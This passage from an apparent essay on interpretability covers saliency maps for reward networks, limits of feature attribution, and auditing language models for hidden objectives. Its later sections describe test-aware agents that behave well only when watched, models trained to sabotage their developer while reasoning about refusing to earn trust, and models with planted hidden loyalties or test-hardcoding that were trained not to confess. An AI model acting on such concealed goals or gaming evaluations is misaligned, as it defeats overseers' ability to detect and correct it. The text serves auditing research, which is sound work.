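When designers can't write down a formula for what they want, they sometimes train a network to output the reward. This network should assign a reward of 0 to the key and 1 to the chest, so a saliency map of it should distinguish ends from means. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, made what they believed were the first such maps. They also expected objectives to be easier to understand than policies, much as one can predict that a driver will reach the airport without predicting the turns.

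One study trained reward networks on the true rewards from an expert's play, which is easier than learning from human judgements. In a small grid, the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The network took as input the frames before and after each move. To detect whether the agent had reached the goal, it should have compared the goal's position before the move with the agent's position afterwards. But the gradient map was bright almost entirely on the later frame.

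Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network was only detecting whether the goal block had disappeared from view, as it does when the agent covers it. They tested this with frames they made by hand. The network output a reward near 1 when there was no goal block, about 0 when there were two and the agent was on one of them, and a negative reward when there were many. The map had pointed them to the right frame, but they needed the handmade frames to find out how the network used it.

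Despite this mistake, agents trained on the network's reward in a new environment with two goal blocks did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise, so reaching a goal still brought the highest reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that the network would fail badly if the environment contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, because it would reward the agent for using that object.

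In Seaquest, the brightest part of the map was the score display. The display changes at the moment of reward, so the network could detect a reward from the changing pixels without reading the number. In Breakout, the display updates one step later, and the network relied on the ball instead. Removing the display made the Seaquest network's output much noisier. An agent trained on that output scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display present, the figures were 712 and 1,746, so removing the brightest feature did not lower the agent's score as a fraction of the true-reward agent's score.

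A saliency map does not distinguish changes in reward that affect what an agent should do from changes that don't. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the best policy unchanged. Let Φ be 0.5 while the agent holds a key and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The agent now gets 0.45 for picking up the key, loses 0.05 for each step it carries it, and gets 0.5 instead of 1 for the chest. When discounted, these changes cancel out over the episode. A map of this reward function would be bright over the key even though the best policy is the same.

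Even a correct reward function doesn't guarantee that an agent trained on it has the right goal, as the CoinRun agent showed.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the package that approximates Shapley values, meet both conditions.

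Let x, the only feature two critics use, measure how near an agent is to a wall, from 0 (far away) to 1 (touching it). Both critics forecast 0.5 at x = 0. The first critic's forecast rises steadily to 0.9 at the wall, while the second's rises to 1.0 at x = 0.8 and then falls to 0.9 at the wall. For an agent touching the wall, with x = 0 as the baseline, x must receive an attribution of 0.4 for both critics, because that is the total difference in forecast. But a small step back from the wall lowers the first critic's forecast and raises the second's.

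Their main theorem extends this to many features. For any two ways the output might respond to a feature near the actual input, such as rising and falling, a rule that uses only the attribution can't reliably do better than guessing which is true. If the rule correctly classifies every rising model at least 70% of the time, it must also classify some falling model as rising at least 70% of the time.

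The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes one is asking about, as a black screen usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks easily can. The theorem does not apply to the three critics above because they are weighted sums.

This is a worst-case result, so attribution methods could do better on the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. However, none of the networks was a reinforcement learning agent, and the image tests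 concerned single pixels. A claim about a goal usually concerns a whole object, so these results don't show how well attributions summed over an object, such as a coin, would do.

Other theoretical work suggests when attributions might succeed. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that attributions to groups can work. For the coin and the wall, this would mean giving the pair a single joint score of 0.4. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows the set of functions the model might be computing. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, so one must know in advance that the function is simpler for the gradient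 to be informative.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems leave two other routes open. Gradients reliably answer questions about sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, one can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. If its output can't change faster than a known rate L, and one wants to detect a change of at least ε when a feature moves by up to δ, then n random trials succeed with probability

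1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a 92% chance for one pixel. For ten pixels that can vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance of over 90% takes about 20,000 trials, because the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features. A good hypothesis makes most of these trials unnecessary. For example, someone who suspects that an agent ignores coins can move the coin instead of trying every combination of pixels.

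### What each approach costs and misses

| | Saliency map | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | access to the network and a choice of output | a situation where the candidate goals predict different actions |
| Cost | from one pass to a few hundred per frame for common methods, plus interpretation | building the situations and running many episodes |
| Covers | all visible features, but only in the chosen frames | the whole agent, but only in the chosen situations |
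| Can miss | redundant features, goals without pixels, and whether an object is an end or a means | goals nobody thought of, rare situations, and agents that act differently when tested |

Behavioural testing takes many trials to detect a wrong goal that an agent pursues only in rare situations. If the agent pursues it in one situation out of 1,000, then 300 randomly chosen tests have a 74% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 tests. A saliency map made in ordinary situations could reveal the feature that triggers the behaviour only if the network already responds to that feature's absence or to small changes in it.

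An agent that behaves well only when tested can pass any number of tests. Suppose an actor's preference for the coin over running right is 3t − 1, where t is 1 if something on the screen indicates a test and 0 otherwise. The actor prefers the coin by 2 in every test and prefers running right by 1 elsewhere, so more tests of the same kind would only strengthen the wrong conclusion that it always prefers the coin.

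A saliency map could expose this agent, because masking the cue would reverse its preference. But if two cues were present and either was enough, masking one would change nothing, as with the coin and the wall. The researcher would also have to realise that the bright patch indicated a test. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, maps were much less useful when nobody knew which cue to look for.

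### Language models with hidden objectives

Some language models already reason about whether they are in a test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, Claude's developer. In one audit conversation, a supposed employee pressed a saboteur to deploy another model without authorisation. The saboteur's written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage and considered that, if this was a test, refusing might earn it trust and more freedom later. It then refused, so its visible action looked correct and only its reasoning revealed its goal.

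In the full experiment, an automated agent held about 2,100 conversations across the three saboteurs and two harmless models. A human auditor then spent up to two hours with the results and identified all five models correctly. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. It had found clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it combined thousands of them. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, and they leave models that recognise tests and behave well in them to future work.

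The ambiguity that Amin and Singh describe applies largely unchanged to language models, since many objectives can produce the same helpful answers. Value maps carry over less well because they need a critic, which many language models lack. A saliency map could still show which words in a prompt affect the probability of the next word. But pursuing an objective can take many words and actions, and the map for any one of them may show only one step towards that objective.

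Researchers have instead tried other ways of examining models' internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, in versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each version on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. None of this training involved a critic. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each of the 56 resulting models and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

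| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Generated prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Generated openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's outputs, with another language model supplying varied prompts. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models. For models trained more thoroughly not to confess, these tools did slightly worse than conversation alone. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

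Inspection made a large difference in some cases. One of the easier models opposed AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this through conversation alone in only one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator noticed features related to regulation, asked about AI policy and succeeded in eight runs. With prompting tools, the investigator succeeded in 15.

One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator then asked general questions about coding and failed to identify the cheating. A saliency map can fail in the same way, by highlighting something relevant without leading the investigator to the right hypothesis. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) similarly argues that probes can classify whether a model has a misaligned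 objective but can't describe the objective. It proposes training models to report their objectives.

Other audits give mixed evidence about behaviour alone. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, and another in which outputs weren't enough to identify deliberately underperforming models. Audits also take researchers a lot of time, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that it is hard to know whether an audit has caught everything.

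AuditBench avoids that last difficulty because the behaviours in its models were planted deliberately and are therefore known. But each was planted directly through narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces in a network than an objective that develops gradually during ordinary training. The success rates may therefore be higher than they would be for models whose objectives nobody chose.
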